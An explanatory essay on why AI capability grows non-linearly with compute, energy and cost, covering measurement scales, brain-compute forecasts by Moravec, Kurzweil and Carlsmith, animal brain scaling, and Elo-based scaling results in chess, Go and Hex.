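# Why intelligence does not scale linearly with compute or energy, and what that means for measures of intelligence per unit cost

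## How capability, compute, energy and cost are measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems generally improve when developers and users put more computation, money or energy into them, but the gains rarely keep pace. A tenfold increase may add a few points to a test score, or nothing if it falls short of some threshold. Ratios such as "intelligence per dollar" or "intelligence per watt" therefore depend on the amount of money or power used and on the tasks chosen for testing. Forecasters want such ratios because a steady trend in one would let them estimate when a given ability will become affordable. Buyers want them so that they can rank systems by a single number.

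"Intelligence" in these ratios always means some measure of capability, or how well a system performs on a stated set of tasks. Usually the tasks form a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or jobs with a scoring rule, often the percentage that the system gets right. No measure is generally accepted. Late in 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), proposed comparing models by how well they predict text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief scientist (Kaplan, 2026), pointed out that this number does not depend on the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

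### Compute

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* (2026), which presents figures from the research group Epoch AI, counts a combined multiply-and-add as two operations and does not adjust for numerical precision, although a high-precision operation may be worth more than a low-precision one.

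Training compute is the computation used to build a model. A language model, a program that produces text, is trained in two stages. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers until the model predicts a very large body of text well. In reinforcement learning, the developer has the model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever led to good results. Inference compute is the computation used to run the finished model. It grows with the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model reads and writes, so a long chain of reasoning uses more compute than a short reply. A developer pays for a model's training once, but every question adds to the cost of inference.

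Developers often keep training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. If a developer discloses that it used 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 45 days, and each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, the maximum is about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Large training runs typically reach only 30 to 50% of the peak, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. The estimate is therefore 3.5 to 5.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Other estimates can be much less certain. Epoch AI attaches a margin of about threefold in either direction to its confident estimates, tenfold to its likely ones and 31-fold to its speculative ones, so the ends of a speculative range are almost a thousandfold apart. Any ratio with such an estimate as its denominator has the same uncertainty.

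### Energy, cost and price

Energy is measured in joules. Power is the rate of energy use, measured in watts, and one watt is one joule per second. A chip that draws 700 watts and finishes a job in 10 seconds uses 7,000 joules. A chip that draws 300 watts but takes 40 seconds for the same job uses 12,000 joules, which is more energy despite the lower power.

Chip makers quote operations per second per watt, which equals operations per joule and so measures energy efficiency. A test score is not a rate, so dividing it by watts ignores how long the test took. If two systems earn the same score at the same power but one takes twice as long, the slower one uses twice the energy and still has the same score per watt.

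Measured energy use also depends on which equipment is counted. Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) reports that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules, in May 2025. Specialised AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours of this, and the ordinary processors and memory alongside them used another 0.06. With a narrower boundary and a sample of busier machines, the paper's estimate is 0.10 watt-hours. This 2.4-fold difference comes entirely from the accounting, and it would change any figure for capability per joule by the same factor.

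Cost is similarly ambiguous, because it can mean what a producer spends on chips, electricity, buildings and staff, or the price a customer pays, usually per million tokens. If a company halves its price to win customers, their capability per dollar doubles even though the computation is unchanged. The producer's cost per answer also depends on how many answers the cost of training is spread over. Training that cost $100 million adds one cent per answer over ten billion answers, but a tenth of a cent over a hundred billion. The price of a task depends on the number of tokens used as well as the price per token. A problem costs the customer ten cents with a model that uses 50,000 tokens at $2 per million, but five cents with one that uses 5,000 tokens at $10 per million.

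### Five shapes of curve

Capability is easiest to think of as a curve of score *s* against resource *x*, where the resource is compute, energy or money.

| Shape | Formula | Effect of ten times the resource |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | *s* = *kx* | ten times the score |
| Power law | *s* = *ax*ᵇ | score multiplied by 10ᵇ (3.2 times if *b* = 0.5) |
| Logarithmic | *s* = *a* + *k* log₁₀ *x* | *k* more points |
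| S-shaped | flat, steep, flat again | little, then much, then little |
| Step | zero below a threshold, full marks above | nothing, unless it crosses the threshold |

Linear returns are common for quantity of work. With twice as many chips, a company can answer twice as many customer questions in an hour, at the same quality. The other four shapes describe how quality changes.

In a power law, multiplying the resource by a fixed factor multiplies the score by a fixed factor. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reports a power law between the length of a task and the compute needed for it in *More compute, more capability* (2026). The fewest tokens any system used to solve a task grew in proportion to the time a skilled human would need, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0. At a power of 0.7, a task that takes a human ten times as long needs about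 five times the tokens.

On a logarithmic curve, each multiplication of the resource by a fixed factor adds the same number of points. This pattern underlies a popular claim in the industry that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources spent on it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes in a 2026 review of capability measures that many studies report a curve close to this when a finished model gets more compute per task. The pattern cannot continue indefinitely on a percentage score, because gaining ten points for each tenfold increase, for example, would eventually take a system past 100.

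Scores with a ceiling tend to follow an S-shaped curve instead when the horizontal axis is logarithmic. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple mechanism. Suppose a question takes a hundred steps and a mistake in any step makes the answer wrong. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time answers 0.6% of these questions correctly. At 99% per step it answers 37%, and at 99.9% it answers 90%. Even if the error rate per step falls smoothly as a power law of compute, the test score stays near zero, then rises steeply and flattens out.

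Measured capability rises in steps when a task counts only once it is complete. AISI runs a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model it tested could finish it on fewer than 30 million tokens. The step is sharp partly because of the scoring. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the same institute, divides the exercise into 32 milestones and credits each one, so partial progress shows up long before the end.

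An observed curve may also flatten for reasons unrelated to the model. On a test of medical conversations, every model that AISI tried stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps little where a system cannot check its own work, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that time limits and caps on the number of turns can produce the same plateau. They found that scores on several benchmarks in mathematics, software and general knowledge kept rising well past the budgets that evaluators normally allow, so a single published score is often lower than the model would reach with a larger budget.

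### Average and marginal return

The average return is total capability divided by total cost. The marginal return is the extra capability that the next unit of cost buys. If capability is proportional to cost, the two are equal, and a single "capability per dollar" figure describes the system at any level of spending. If capability follows a power law in cost with exponent *b*, the marginal return is *b* times the average, so with *b* = 0.5 the next dollar buys half as much capability as the average dollar did.

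The gap widens without limit on a logarithmic curve. Take a system that scores 20 points for $1 and gains 10 points with each tenfold increase in spending:

| Spending | Score | Points per dollar | Points from the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 20 | 20 | 3.0 |
| $10 | 30 | 3 | 0.41 |
| $100 | 40 | 0.4 | 0.043 |
| $1,000 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.0043 |

The same system's points per dollar fall 400-fold from the top row to the bottom. Two different systems, one run at $1 and the other at $1,000, could show the same gap solely because their budgets differ.

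The average return on such a curve rises at first and then falls. If *s* = *a* + *k* ln *x*, the average *s*/*x* peaks when the score equals *k*, which is 4.3 points here with the natural logarithm. The system in the table reaches that peak at a spending of less than three cents. A buyer who chose the budget with the most points per dollar would therefore end up with a system that gets almost nothing right. Above that budget, the cheaper of any two systems on the curve has the better ratio.

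### Scales of measurement

So far the scores have behaved like ordinary numbers, which one can divide as one pleases. Whether that is legitimate depends on the scale. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales by the changes one can make to the numbers without losing information. An ordinal scale records only order, so any relabelling that keeps the order will do. An interval scale also has equal units: one may multiply all the values by a constant and add another, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale has equal units and a true zero, so that only multiplication is open, as in converting inches to centimetres. Mass, length, joules and dollars all lie on ratio scales. (Stevens had a fourth type, for numbers that serve merely as names, like those on football shirts.)

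Dividing one measurement by another gives a meaningful result only on a ratio scale, where zero means none of the quantity being measured. The encyclopedia article *Measurement and Measurement Theory* compares a day at 90 degrees Fahrenheit with one at 45. The first looks twice as warm, but in Celsius the temperatures are 32.2 and 7.2 degrees, and the first looks four and a half times as warm. On the Kelvin scale, where zero means no heat, it is 9% warmer.

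Moving the zero point of a capability scale can reverse a ranking of AI systems by points per dollar. Suppose one system scores 10 points for $1 and another scores 50 points for $10, on an interval scale whose zero is set by convention. The first gets 10 points per dollar and the second gets 5. If the zero moves up by eight points, the differences between scores stay the same, but the first system now gets 2 points per dollar and the second gets 4.2.

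Stevens classed intelligence tests as ordinal scales, though he thought they were meant to approximate interval scales and that nobody needs to define zero intelligence. Benchmark scores are harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* notes that Stevens later put counts and probabilities on "absolute" scales, which have a natural unit and a true zero. A percentage of right answers is both a count and an estimated probability, so fifty right answers are twice as many as twenty-five. But when the percentage is used to measure the ability behind the answers, its units are no longer equal. METR points out that going from 95 to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40 to 45%. Fogelson and colleagues add that researchers typically choose a metric because it ranks models correctly, without requiring the size of the gaps to mean anything.

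The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (1993), object that users of Stevens's scheme ignore decades of developments in data analysis. Stevens himself conceded that calculations forbidden on an ordinal scale often give fruitful results. Ratios can also become meaningful when people agree on a zero. *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement* gives the example of mountain heights, where "twice as high" makes sense once everyone measures from sea level. A ratio of scores is therefore legitimate if whoever uses it states the zero and the unit and can defend them. A ratio of costs needs no such defence, because "this system reaches the same score for half the money" stays true however one relabels the scores.

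### Two models on one test

Suppose that on a 100-question test, model A gets 50% right for a total of $1 and model B gets 95% right for $10. Accuracy is one reasonable measure of how good they are. Another is the odds, meaning right answers divided by wrong ones, which are 50/50 = 1 for A and 95/5 = 19 for B. A third is the natural logarithm of the odds, which many designers of educational tests prefer because it has no ceiling and treats success and failure symmetrically.

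| Measure | A | B | A per dollar | B per dollar | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 50 | 95 | 50 | 9.5 | A ahead 5.3-fold |
| Odds | 1 | 19 | 1 | 1.9 | B ahead 1.9-fold |
| Log-odds | 0 | 2.94 | 0 | 0.29 | no meaningful ratio |

Accuracy, odds and log-odds all rank B above A, since each is an order-preserving relabelling of the others, but they disagree about the size of the gap and anything that depends on it. A true zero is not enough to pick a winner, because accuracy and odds both have one. One must also decide which measure's units count as equal. A has 50% accuracy, so its log-odds are zero and B comes out infinitely better per dollar on that measure. Below 50%, log-odds are negative, so raising a model's price appears to improve its log-odds per dollar. A model with 40% accuracy has log-odds of −0.41, and if its price rises from $1 to $10, its log-odds per dollar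 go from −0.41 to −0.041.

The result also depends on where the accuracy scale starts. If each question has four choices, random guessing scores 25% on average, so one could reasonably count only the points above 25%. A then gets 25 points per dollar and B gets 7, which reduces A's lead from 5.3-fold to 3.6-fold.

Which option is better can depend on how the buyer uses the answers. If she can spot every wrong answer for free and ask again, with the same chance of success each time, accuracy per dollar gives the right ranking, because it is the inverse of the cost per success (the price of one attempt divided by the probability that it works). More often, some wrong answers get through and do damage. B costs $9 more than A and turns 45 wrong answers into right ones, or 20 cents each. She should buy B if replacing a wrong answer with a right one is worth more than 20 cents to her, and A if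 it is worth less.

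## Charts of computing power per dollar compared with brains

The earliest charts of machine intelligence against money used computing speed rather than test scores. The roboticist Hans Moravec in 1998, and the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil in 2005, plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 of computing hardware could perform. On the same axis they marked their estimates of how fast the brains of insects, mice and humans work. They expected cheap hardware to be powerful enough for human intelligence once the machine curve reached the human level.

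### How Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had written programs that do a similar job. He estimated that the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Scaling by size in the same way gives roughly 30,000 MIPS for a mouse's brain, which weighs a little under half a gram, and 70 MIPS for a bee's, which is about a cubic millimetre.

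The result depends heavily on scaling by volume. The retina contains roughly 100 million neurons (nerve cells) and the brain 86 billion, so scaling by neuron count would multiply the retina's figure by about 860. That would put the brain near 10¹² instructions a second, a hundred times lower than the volume-based estimate.

Kurzweil counted connections between neurons instead. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, and got 2 × 10¹⁶. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he scaled up computer models of parts of the hearing system and the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. He got 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ and adopted 10¹⁶ to be cautious. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom did a similar multiplication with 5,000 connections per neuron, 100 signals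 a second and five bits per signal, and got about 10¹⁷.

Moravec forecast that cheap machines would have the computing power needed to match a human brain in the 2020s. According to a list in the magazine *Computerwoche*, Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second in 2020, that computers would simulate an entire human brain by 2025, and that by 2030 $1,000 would buy a thousand times the power of a brain.

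### Carlsmith's range

The most careful estimate is in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, compared four methods and consulted more than 30 experts.

Carlsmith's mechanistic method estimates the operations needed to imitate the brain's working parts. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another, and neurons fire on average perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If imitating the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 floating-point operations, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Bostrom assumes 100 signals a second per synapse, at least a hundred times Carlsmith's figure, and this difference accounts for most of the gap between their estimates.

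Moravec's functional method takes a part of the brain that software can already imitate and scales up the computing power the software needs to the size of the whole brain. Another method uses physics to set an upper limit. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so it cannot erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If a floating-point operation corresponds to at least one erased bit, the brain's computation is equivalent to at most that many operations a second. Carlsmith's fourth method uses the amount of information the brain moves between its parts, on the reasoning that a computer that communicates as much may be able to compute as much.

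Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software, which he thought might be very hard to create. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP per second is needed at under 10%. That upper bound is a million times his central figure, and the range from his mechanistic method alone spans a factor of 10,000.

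### What the charts measure well

Dollars and arithmetic operations are both measured on ratio scales, so these charts can measure the price of computation well. The economist William Nordhaus built the longest careful series. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), he compared the cost of standard calculations, starting with those done by hand, and found a 1.7-trillion-fold to 76-trillion-fold improvement, depending on the standard used. Almost all of it came after the Second World War. In a 2001 version of the work, he estimated that the gain in the century before the war was perhaps tenfold and that growth averaged 55% a year from 1940 to 2001.

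Kurzweil concluded that the percentage growth rate of computing power per dollar is itself increasing. Steady percentage growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but the Foresight Institute's *progress in computational power*, a redrawing of his chart, shows a curve that bends upward. *moores law over 125 years* (2023), an investor's update of the chart, shows a doubling every two years over the long run and every year for the past 35.

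In the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil explained the bend with a model. Let *V* be the calculations per second that a unit of cost buys and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that better computers help people add to *W*, so that d*W*/d*t* is proportional to *V*. Both quantities then grow exponentially. If the resources society puts into computing also grow exponentially, the doubling time keeps shrinking.

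Epoch AI's *chip performance per dollar* covers 24 types of AI chip and weights each by how much buyers spent on it. Between early 2023 and the end of 2025, the performance bought by the average dollar grew 49% a year after inflation (90% confidence interval 36 to 66%), which means it doubled every 1.7 years. That is close to Nordhaus's average and well short of a doubling every year. Growth was 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

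However, the two series measure different things. Kurzweil plotted ordinary computers, whereas Epoch AI tracks data-centre chips at the price their owner paid. Nvidia's price includes a large profit margin, while Google and Amazon design their own chips and pay something closer to manufacturing cost. This is partly why one of Google's chips appears to give 5.9 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's H100.

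Epoch AI's figures can be used to check the forecasts. At the end of 2025, a dollar bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, a unit that multiplies each operation by the number of binary digits it handles. In 16-bit arithmetic, $1,000 therefore bought about 9 × 10¹³ operations per second. The table shows what each estimate of the brain implies, counting every 16-bit operation as one calculation and assuming the 49% rate holds both before and after 2025.

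| Brain estimate (operations per second) | Cost of that speed, end of 2025 | Year in which $1,000 buys it |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | $110 | 2020 |
| 10¹⁴ | $1,100 | 2026 |
| 10¹⁵ | $11,000 | 2032 |
| 10¹⁶ | $110,000 | 2037 |
| 10¹⁷ | $1.1 million | 2043 |
| 10²¹ | $11 billion | 2066 |

Moravec's hardware forecast was about right, given his own estimate of 10¹⁴. Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ is due around 17 years late, or 15 to 21 years late across Epoch AI's confidence interval. Adjusting for his use of 1999 dollars, which are worth nearly twice as much, brings the date forward by less than two years. Kurzweil's forecast for 2030 looks likely to miss by a factor of about 20,000. The predicted date when machines will match people depends more on the choice of row than on any error in the trend, since Carlsmith's mechanistic range alone moves it by 23 years.

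### From equal compute to equal intelligence

Anyone who reads the crossing point as the arrival of human-level machines is assuming that a computer with as many operations per second as a brain can do what the brain does. Nothing on the chart supports this assumption. A chip performs the same number of operations per second whether it is running a capable language model or multiplying random numbers.

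Moravec used the history of his field to argue that slow hardware had held back AI. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that in the early 1970s his mainframe was far too slow for simple stereo vision, while his adviser, John McCarthy, held that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked ideas. Moravec's *AI's Sudden Boil* attributes thirty years of slow progress to hardware. From 1960 to 1990, the price of the computers that researchers used fell from millions of dollars to a few thousand, but the power available to each program stayed near 1 MIPS, which he rated below an insect. After 1990, that power doubled every year, reaching 1,000 MIPS by 2000.

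Computation became roughly a thousand times cheaper between 1960 and 1990, but according to Moravec, the computing power available to AI programs barely grew because researchers bought cheaper machines instead of more powerful ones. This complicates measures of intelligence per unit cost, because compute per dollar shows how much computation someone could buy, which may be very different from how much anyone uses.

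In a 1998 exchange on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the economist Robin Hanson argued to Moravec that if the speed of the typical researcher's computer drives progress, giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest would speed it up greatly. He asked whether Moravec would endorse that, or whether what mattered was the fastest machine available to anyone. In the same discussion, Moravec held that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as trillions of operations a second. That is a reason to think fast hardware is necessary, but it also implies that it is not sufficient.

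One experiment comes close to directly testing whether brain-scale computing power is enough for intelligence. In 2024 Wenlian Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated a network of 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as in a human brain, on about 14,000 graphics chips. The network reproduced some of the signals seen in brain scans, but it could not hold a conversation or solve a problem. It used far more arithmetic than Moravec's estimate requires, but it lacked the detailed wiring and the learning of a real brain. Software matters in conventional AI too, where better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result from year to year.

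*Singularity missed* (2024), a critic's blog post, questions whether brains belong on the same chart as computers and concludes that progress is at least 23 years behind the forecasts. The first point is sound, but the delay is harder to judge because it depends on which animal one thinks today's machines resemble. A language model can write essays, which no insect can do, but it uses far more power than an insect needs to fly through a cluttered room.

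### Energy, neurons and brain size in animals

Comparing animal brains provides a separate check, because species differ enormously in brain size and brain energy use. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a uniform liquid and counting the cell nuclei in samples of it. Her paper *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (2011) combines such counts with measurements of glucose use in six species of rodents and primates, including humans. Energy use per neuron varied by only 40% across these species, so a brain's energy use is nearly proportional to its number of neurons, at about 6 kilocalories a day per billion. For the human brain, this comes to about 520 kilocalories a day, or 25 watts.

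If ability followed total neurons, elephants would be more intelligent than people. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted the neurons of an African elephant in *The Elephant Brain in Numbers* (2014):

| | Human | African elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Brain mass | 1.5 kg | 4.6 kg |
| All neurons | 86 billion | 257 billion |
| Neurons in the cerebellum | 69 billion | 251 billion |
| Neurons in the cerebral cortex | 16 billion | 5.6 billion |

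Her explanation is that the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of perception and reasoning, matters most, and humans have almost three times as many neurons there as elephants do. Energy use also complicates the comparison, because a neuron in the cortex uses at least ten times as much energy as one in the cerebellum. But researchers using a different counting method reported in 2014 that the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the human number. Either that count is wrong or something besides the number of cortical neurons matters.

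Brain size predicts ability better among similarly built animals. Deaner, Isler and colleagues (2007) pooled studies of problem-solving across non-human primates and found that overall brain size predicted a species' performance better than brain size relative to body size did.

Among humans, the relationship between brain volume and intelligence is positive but weak. Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) combined 88 studies covering more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence-test scores, so differences in volume account for about 6% of the variation in scores. Someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average, or roughly 10%, would be expected to score 3.6 IQ points above average. Gignac and Bates (2017) argued that short, crude tests had lowered the estimate and that the correlation is nearer 0.4 for the best tests, which would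 still account for only about a sixth of the variation.

These findings refute the general rule that equal numbers of neurons, or equal watts, mean equal intelligence, but they are a poor guide to how machines improve with scale. Nobody has given elephants and people the same test, and human brains vary too little in size to show what a tenfold increase would do. A developer can train the same design at a hundred different sizes and test each one. Neurons each use a fixed amount of energy, but the number of computations chips perform per joule has risen for decades, a trend behind Stanford's "intelligence per watt".

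### Compute is more than one quantity

The machine side of the chart depends on number format, because modern AI chips can work in several formats and perform more operations a second when each number has fewer digits. Epoch AI's *peak performance hardware on different precisions* puts the growth of chip speed in 16-bit arithmetic at 36% a year, with further gains from formats designed for AI. Multiplying operations by digits, as the price series does, puts the formats on one scale, but the result is still a chip's theoretical peak.

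Running a language model also requires moving data. Suppose a model consists of 100 billion numbers of one byte each, and the hardware performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and reads 3 × 10¹² bytes a second from memory. Producing one token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations, or 0.2 milliseconds of arithmetic. But the hardware must read all 10¹¹ bytes of the model for each token, which takes 33 milliseconds. With a single user, the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time, and doubling their speed would barely reduce the time per token.

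Operators get around this by serving many users at once, so that each reading of the model produces a token for each of them. But each conversation needs its own stored record of the text the model has already processed, and these records become very large for AI agents, which work through long tasks by calling other software. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, notes that the results of each tool call add to the text an agent must keep in view, that the agent's replies are often only a few hundred tokens long, and that the same opening text returns at every turn. When the records fill the memory, the operator cannot add more users, and the arithmetic units and the memory connection may both be underused at the same time. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) identifies this shortage of memory capacity as a limit that the usual models of chip performance miss, and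 predicts that communication between chips will be the next bottleneck.

For this reason Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index in November 2026. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) explains that the index counts memory and communication between chips as well as operations. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies the index to chip sales and estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its capacity for raw 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Capacity for agents per unit of arithmetic therefore rose about 1.8-fold, largely because newer chips are better suited to the work. Epoch AI expects the pace to slow.

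Both figures describe total capacity, not capacity per dollar, but the same problem affects prices. A buyer who chooses chips by operations per dollar may end up able to run fewer agents than one who pays more for memory. Moravec's book chapter *Power and Presence* (1998) partly allows for this by rating machines and animals on both speed and memory, based on the smallest general-purpose computer that could imitate their behaviour.

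## Chess and Go programs

Board games provide good measures of both computing power and ability, whereas the charts comparing computers with brains measured only computing power. Chess programs have played complete games since 1957, players have used much the same rating system since the 1960s, and programmers usually know how many positions a second their machines examine.

### Elo ratings and playing strength

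The physicist Arpad Elo devised the chess rating system, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. If a player's rating is *D* points above her opponent's, her expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)), where a win counts as one and a draw as a half. The expected score is 50% for equal players, 76% for a player 200 points ahead, and 91% for one 400 points ahead.

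Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change none of these predictions. Elo is therefore an interval scale in Stevens's sense, and its zero point is arbitrary.

Elo ratings are based on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player a strength *γ*. Player A's expected score against B is *γ*(A) / (*γ*(A) + *γ*(B)). Fogelson and colleagues compare this to a lottery in which each player holds *γ* tickets and one random draw decides the game. The Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of *γ*. Strength has a true zero, which describes a player who never scores, so it makes sense to call one player twice as strong as another.

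Both measures assume that if A beats B and B beats C, A will usually beat C. This is not true in some games, and in rock-paper-scissors the ratings are useless.

### How strength rises with compute

A chess program looks ahead through the moves open to each side and judges the positions it reaches. The number of positions multiplies with each extra ply (a single move by one side). For Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it grew about a thousandfold every four plies, according to *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* by Hsu (1999), the machine's chip designer. That is a factor of 5.6 per ply, so a machine ten times as fast could see only about 1.3 plies further. If each ply adds a similar number of rating points, the rating rises with the logarithm of compute.

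*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compares the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with the positions per second they examined, which grew about 10⁸-fold. The ratings come from games against people until 2006 and from games between programs after that. Each tenfold increase in compute went with a gain of 242 Elo points, close to the 200 that Deep Blue's designers had assumed when planning their hardware. For Go, the gain was 246 points per tenfold increase, based on 104 programs since 1990. The paper gives two figures for the growth in Go compute, a hundred billion-fold and 390 million-fold. The smaller one fits its statement that compute doubled every year.

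Differences in compute account for 88% of the variation in chess ratings and 49% in Go. These percentages overstate the contribution of hardware, because programmers improved their methods over the same decades and the analysis counts any software progress that kept pace with compute as an effect of compute. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figure includes the effect of the new algorithms needed to use bigger machines.

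Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, avoided this problem by keeping the method fixed and varying the compute. He used DeepMind's AlphaZero method, in which a neural network learns a game by playing against itself, with a search through possible moves to improve its choices. He trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, with compute limits from 10¹² operations on the smallest to 10¹⁷ on the largest. He then played 2,800 saved versions of these networks against one another, with 1,024 games for each pairing.

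On every board, the best rating for a given amount of training compute followed an S-shaped curve. It stayed near random play, climbed by 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and leveled off at perfect play. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) ran similar experiments on Connect Four and Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players rotate parts of the board. They trained networks of many sizes, repeated each run six times, and rated 1,326 players in Connect Four and 714 in Pentago. In both games the best players gained about 220 points per tenfold increase in training compute. The gains ended when the players came within about ten points of a perfect or near-perfect opponent.

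If Elo rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, Bradley-Terry strength is a power law in compute, with an exponent equal to 1/400 of the Elo gain from a tenfold increase in compute.

| Game | Compute measured | Elo per tenfold increase | Exponent for strength | Expected score with ten times the opponent's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Speed while playing | 242 | 0.61 | 80% |
| Go | Speed while playing | 246 | 0.62 | 80% |
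| Hex | Training | 500 | 1.25 | 95% |
| Connect Four, Pentago | Training | 220 | 0.55 | 78% |

Jones found that a Hex program with twice its opponent's compute wins roughly two games in three. The same would happen if each side drew one random number per unit of compute and the side with the highest number won. He suggested that a program might have a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, but regarded the match between Hex and this model as a coincidence unless it was also found in other games. Neumann and Gros did not find it in the games they studied, where doubling compute gives an expected score of about 59%. They do not know why Hex is different, but suggest that the cause may be the game itself or that Jones made his networks deeper as well as wider.

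### Training compute against compute at play

A program like AlphaZero uses compute both to train its network and to search for each move. Jones varied the size of the search for programs already trained on the 9×9 board and found that training compute and search compute can replace each other. With ten times the training compute, a program could reach the same rating using about a fifteenth of the compute during play, until the search had shrunk to a single position.

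He was surprised, because search during a game had seemed to need much less compute than training for the same gain in strength. His explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to prepare the network for every position that might come up.

Whether heavier training reduces total compute depends on how many moves the program will play. Suppose training takes 10¹⁵ operations and each move takes 10⁹. Training with ten times the compute adds 9 × 10¹⁵ operations and saves about 9.3 × 10⁸ per move at the same strength, so it reduces total compute after roughly ten million moves. The lightly trained program would therefore use less compute in total for a single tournament, while the heavily trained one would use less for an app with millions of users. A ratio of strength to compute that counts only the compute used during play would favour the heavily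 trained program in both cases.

### Three measures of the same gain

A gain of 200 Elo points multiplies Bradley-Terry strength by 10^(200/400), or about 3.2. Against an opponent who was equally rated before the gain, the expected score rises from 50% to 3.2/4.2, or 76%. Against an opponent who was 800 points behind, it rises from 99.0% to 99.7%. The next table extends this to a program that gains 200 points with every tenfold increase in compute and starts level with an opponent who never improves.

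| Compute | Elo lead | Strength relative to the opponent | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 200 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 100 | 400 | 10 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 32 | 97% |
| 10,000 | 800 | 100 | 99% |

The three columns describe the same games on different scales. Elo rises by equal steps, so its returns are logarithmic. Strength follows a power law with an exponent of 0.5, and each step is larger than the one before. Expected score cannot exceed 100%, and the last tenfold increase adds two percentage points. Fogelson and colleagues show that in a game without draws Bradley-Terry strength could grow without limit, while win rates are bounded, and they extend this contrast to bounded and unbounded scales in general.

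### Strength per watt

Elo points per watt is not a usable measure of strength per watt, because the zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary. Jones set perfect play at zero, so every weaker player has a negative rating, and drawing more power without playing better would appear to improve the ratio, as a higher price did with log-odds.

Dividing Bradley-Terry strength by watts is legitimate, but the result depends on scale. If power is proportional to compute, a chess program with ten times the compute has 4 times the strength but 40% of the strength per watt, so the smallest machine always has the best ratio. In Hex, where strength grows faster than compute, ten times the training compute gives almost 18 times the strength, or about 1.8 times the strength per operation. The larger program has the better ratio until it approaches perfect play.

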